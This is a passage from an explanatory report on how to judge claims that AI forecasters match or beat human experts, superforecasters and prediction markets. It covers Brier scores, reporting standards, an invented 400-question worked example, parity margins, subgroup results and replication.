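With enough questions, a test can establish a lead too small to matter. But a small lead in the score can also reflect a large difference in judgement, because chance limits how well anyone can do. Someone who knows an event's true probability $p$ has an expected Brier score of $p(1-p)$, and no forecaster can expect a lower one. Suppose the home team has a 60% chance of winning each of a series of football games. Someone who knows this has an expected score of 0.24, only 4% lower than the 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. If the true chances were 5% or 95%, someone who knew them would have an expected score of 0.0475, about a third lower than the 0.07 for someone who said 20% or 80% respectively.

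*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) measured how much markets improve on simple models, using more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. The sports model uses only three numbers: how often home teams win and each team's recent record. The film model uses the number of screens and web searches for the film. The table also includes a crude guess that treats all games or all films alike. Errors are given as the square root of the average squared error.

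| What they predicted | Crude guess | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final points difference in football | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Probability of a home win in baseball | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Logarithm of a film's opening revenue | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The market's error was 3% lower than the model's for football and 6% lower for films. On squared error, which the Brier score uses, it was about 6% and 11% lower. Football teams are often evenly matched, so Goel and colleagues also looked at only the games between a winning team and a losing one, where the Las Vegas market still led the model by just 0.3 points. They doubt that gains of a few per cent matter much in policy or business, where the events of interest are infrequent and a prediction is only one part of a decision. They accept that such gains can add up for someone who makes thousands of trades.

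In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander looks at the same numbers differently. Learning which two football teams are playing, and how good they are, cuts the error by 0.8 points, and the market cuts it by another 0.4, or half as much. Alexander thinks the total reduction is small because sports leagues deliberately keep results uncertain, for example by capping what teams can spend on salaries.

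His argument works for football but not for films, where nobody tries to make the results unpredictable. Using the number of screens and searches reduced the film error from 1.90 to 0.69, and adding the market reduced it by only another 0.04. In dollars, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of about 6.7 at first, 2.0 with screens and searches, and 1.9 with the market added.

Alexander also points out that Metaculus's Pro Forecasters beat the Brier score of someone who always says 50% by about 0.13, while the sports markets beat it by only about 0.04. This is good evidence that world events are more predictable than football. But it doesn't show how much better than the Pros anyone could be, because some of the 0.13 comes from easy questions. Nobody needs much skill to see that the United States probably won't bomb Canada next month, but saying 1% instead of 50% improves the score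 on that question by almost 0.25.

Daniel Reeves, a co-author of the 2010 study, disagrees in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. He thinks most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather, so he expects AI to become slightly, but not significantly, better than the best people within a few years. Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70%. He estimates how far using three analogies. For each, he imagines an event that will happen but that a market prices at 50%, and works out the average probability that the best possible AI would give it.

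| If the AI's gain over the best people were like the gain from | Average probability for an event that happens | Brier score on such questions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple models to prediction markets | 54% | 0.23 |
| Professional forecasters to Samotsvety, a leading forecasting team | 56% | 0.22 |
| Top human chess players to chess programs | 62% | 0.19 |

The last column assumes the AI is calibrated, and the market would score 0.25. A calibrated AI could average 54% by saying 64% on half the questions and 36% on the other half, and a user would notice the difference between those forecasts and 50%. The figures are only illustrations. Alexander admits that his conversions are rough and rely partly on AI, and there is no particular reason to expect progress in forecasting to resemble progress in chess.

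This dispute is about the future. Whether a past rise in the minimum wage reduced employment no longer depends on chance, so only the surviving evidence limits how well anyone can judge it. An AI might have more room to improve on human judgement in questions about the past, but an evaluator would also find it harder to prove that it had.

An evaluator who wants to know how large a lead matters can work out what a difference in score costs. Suppose someone has to decide whether to prepare for an event. Preparing for one that doesn't happen wastes a share $c$ of the money at stake, and failing to prepare for one that does happen loses a share $1-c$. It pays to prepare if the probability is above $c$. If $c$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the average loss from relying on a forecast $f$ is

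$$\int_f^1 (1-c)\,dc = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-f)^2 \ \text{ if the event happens,}\qquad \int_0^f c\,dc = \tfrac{1}{2}f^2\ \text{ if it doesn't.}$$

Either way, the loss is half the squared error. Improving the Brier score by 0.010 therefore saves 0.5% of the stake on average, which is $5,000 per decision when $1 million is at stake and $500,000 when $100 million is. The calculation covers a wide mixture of decisions, and someone who always faces the same value of $c$ should use that value instead. But it gives the evaluator a reason for choosing one parity margin over another.

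### What published standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets two levels of requirements for what a developer should report about a human baseline, drawing heavily on a 2025 paper on such baselines by Wei and colleagues. Citing that paper, it criticises developers for saying a model scored "above human average" without making clear how expert the people were.

| | Minimum | For full credit |
|---|---|---|
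| People | Their number and qualifications | How the developer recruited them, and any likely bias, such as taking everyone from one research group |
| Scores | A suitable summary of the human scores | The uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any important difference from the AI's test |
| Conditions | The time allowed and the resources available | How the developer motivated people, how long they spent on a typical question, and any signs of low effort |

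The uncertainty matters because human samples are often small. In a hypothetical example from the standard, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% interval from about 52% to 72%. An AI that scored 68% would beat the experts' average but wouldn't clearly be better than experts of that kind.

A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as thresholds set by a Delphi panel. The standard warns against relying on comparisons with other AI models, because each new model may look only slightly more dangerous than the last while the danger becomes serious. Under the standard, developers should also state what results would have changed their conclusions, and whether they decided this before the test.

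Following the standard makes a claim easier to check but doesn't make the test a good one. The standard covers reporting on chemical and biological tests, so for contested questions evaluators should also report how they combined people's answers, when each side answered, and whether anyone could see a market price or consult an AI. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that the reports included many of its details inconsistently and all omitted a few.

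### An invented test of 400 questions

In this invented example, an AI, 20 specialists and a team of superforecasters forecast the same 400 questions about economic and health policy at the same time, and all the questions resolve within a year. The evaluator averages the specialists' forecasts to make a panel. Before the test, the evaluator sets a parity margin of 0.010. The AI's Brier score is 0.150, and the standard error of each difference is 0.006.

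Prediction markets also exist for 150 of the questions. On those questions, the AI scores 0.152, and the standard error of the difference is 0.010.

| Human or market baseline | Its Brier score | AI's lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average specialist | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.038 to 0.062 |
| Panel of the 20 specialists | 0.165 | 0.015 | 0.003 to 0.027 |
| Superforecaster team | 0.145 | −0.005 | −0.017 to 0.007 |
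| Market price, 150 questions | 0.148 | −0.004 | −0.024 to 0.016 |

The AI clearly beats the average specialist, but 0.035 of its 0.050 lead disappears when the same specialists pool their forecasts. It also beats the panel, but the interval for that lead starts at 0.003, so the true lead could be smaller than the difference the evaluator agreed to ignore.

The superforecaster team scores 0.005 better than the AI, give or take 0.012. That range includes zero, so the test doesn't show that the AI is worse. It doesn't show parity either, because the 90% interval used to test equivalence runs from a team lead of 0.015 to an AI lead of 0.005, which extends past the equivalence margin.

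If the gap stayed at 0.005, the evaluator would need about 1,600 questions to show parity and about 2,200 to show that the AI was worse. With 2,200 questions, both conclusions would be correct, because the AI would be measurably worse than the team but by too little to matter for this purpose.

The comparison with the market is inconclusive, because the AI could still be better or worse than the market by more than the margin.

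These results justify the following sentence:

> On 400 policy questions that resolved within a year, the AI (Brier score 0.150) forecast more accurately than the average specialist (0.200) and a panel of 20 specialists (0.165). The test could not show whether the AI was worse than a superforecaster team (0.145) or equal to it within 0.010. A comparison with market prices on 150 of the questions was also inconclusive.

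A press release might put it this way instead:

> Our AI has superhuman judgement on public policy, outperforming experts and matching superforecasters and prediction markets.

"Outperforming experts" is fair for these specialists. To say "matching" is to treat the failure to find a difference as proof that there is none. "Public policy" includes disputes about causes and values, which the AI wasn't tested on. "Superhuman" is hard to defend when a group of people got the best score in the test.

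Published claims vary just as much. The Straits Times reported in October 2026 that AI models were "already on a par with the best" superforecasters, without naming the questions, the conditions or a margin. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, most claims that bots equal the best people rest on questions that had already resolved, and nobody has reliably reproduced the results on large samples of future questions. Wilson is more careful about the Pro Forecasters' narrow lead in Summer 2026, writing that the sample doesn't provide enough evidence that they were "genuinely ahead".

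An inconclusive result can still be enough for a decision. With $1 million at stake, the superforecaster team's lead of 0.005 would save about $2,500 per decision. Even at the upper end of the 95% interval, the saving would be only $8,500, so a team that charges $20,000 isn't worth hiring. With $100 million at stake, the best estimate of the saving is $250,000, and the user should probably hire the team even though its lead isn't statistically significant.

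### What "reliably" adds

The claim that an AI reliably beats a panel requires more than a better average, because a user with a particular question wants to know whether the AI is likely to be better on questions like that one. The evaluator should therefore separate the results by subject and by how far ahead the forecasts were. Suppose the AI's lead of 0.015 over the panel in the invented test breaks down like this.

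| Questions | Number | AI's lead over the panel | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation and interest rates | 100 | 0.035 | 0.011 to 0.059 |
| Employment | 100 | 0.020 | −0.004 to 0.044 |
| Trade | 100 | 0.020 | −0.004 to 0.044 |
| Health policy | 100 | −0.015 | −0.039 to 0.009 |
| Resolved within three months | 200 | 0.030 | 0.013 to 0.047 |
| Resolved later | 200 | 0.000 | −0.017 to 0.017 |

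If the AI's true lead were the same in all four subjects, chance would produce differences this large only about one time in forty. A health minister who relied on the overall result could easily be choosing the worse adviser. The panel may not be better on health, since the interval includes zero, but the test gives the minister no reason to prefer the AI. The test also doesn't support using the AI for questions more than three months ahead. An evaluator should choose these groups before seeing the scores, because anyone who tries enough ways of dividing 400 questions will find a group on which the AI does badly.

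Real tests often have too few long-range questions for such a breakdown. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the benchmark's resolved questions were mostly data questions and had the shortest time horizons. Any benchmark that includes questions about the next ten years will have this problem at first. Astral Codex Ten discusses an unusual question, the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. Two AI forecasters put it at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander didn't accept the estimates because he thought the question was unlike those on which the systems had proved themselves. His support for such a treaty gave him an obvious motive for thinking so, but the systems' success at predicting elections is little evidence that he was wrong.

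A reliable AI also gives similar answers when asked the same question again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, measures consistency between runs separately from accuracy. It found that models designed to reason at length were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability had improved less than their accuracy.

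Inconsistency raises a forecaster's expected error by an amount that an evaluator can calculate. Suppose an AI's probability for a question varies between runs with a standard deviation of eight percentage points. By the identity for pooled forecasts, a single run's expected squared error is higher than that of the average of many runs by the variance, which is $0.08^2 = 0.0064$. If the AI in the invented test got its 0.150 by averaging many runs, someone who asks it once can expect about 0.156. That increase is larger than the gap between the AI and the superforecaster team, so the evaluator should test the AI the way people will use it.

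The last requirement is to repeat the whole test on new questions. Even if the AI's true lead over the panel is 0.015, a second test of 400 questions has only about a 70% chance of showing a statistically significant lead, and three in a row would all show one only about 35% of the time. One failure to repeat the result is therefore weak evidence against the AI's lead. Combining the tests makes more sense, since pooling three would reduce the standard error from 0.006 to about 0.0035.

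Combining results from several rounds works only if the AI stays the same. The Pro Forecasters have beaten the bots in all of Metaculus's contests, but the team of bots was different each time. Those results are good evidence that the Pros perform consistently, but much weaker evidence about any particular bot. A developer who wants to call a system reliable should keep one version unchanged through several rounds and publish every round's result. If the developer replaces the model, the new version needs its own tests.
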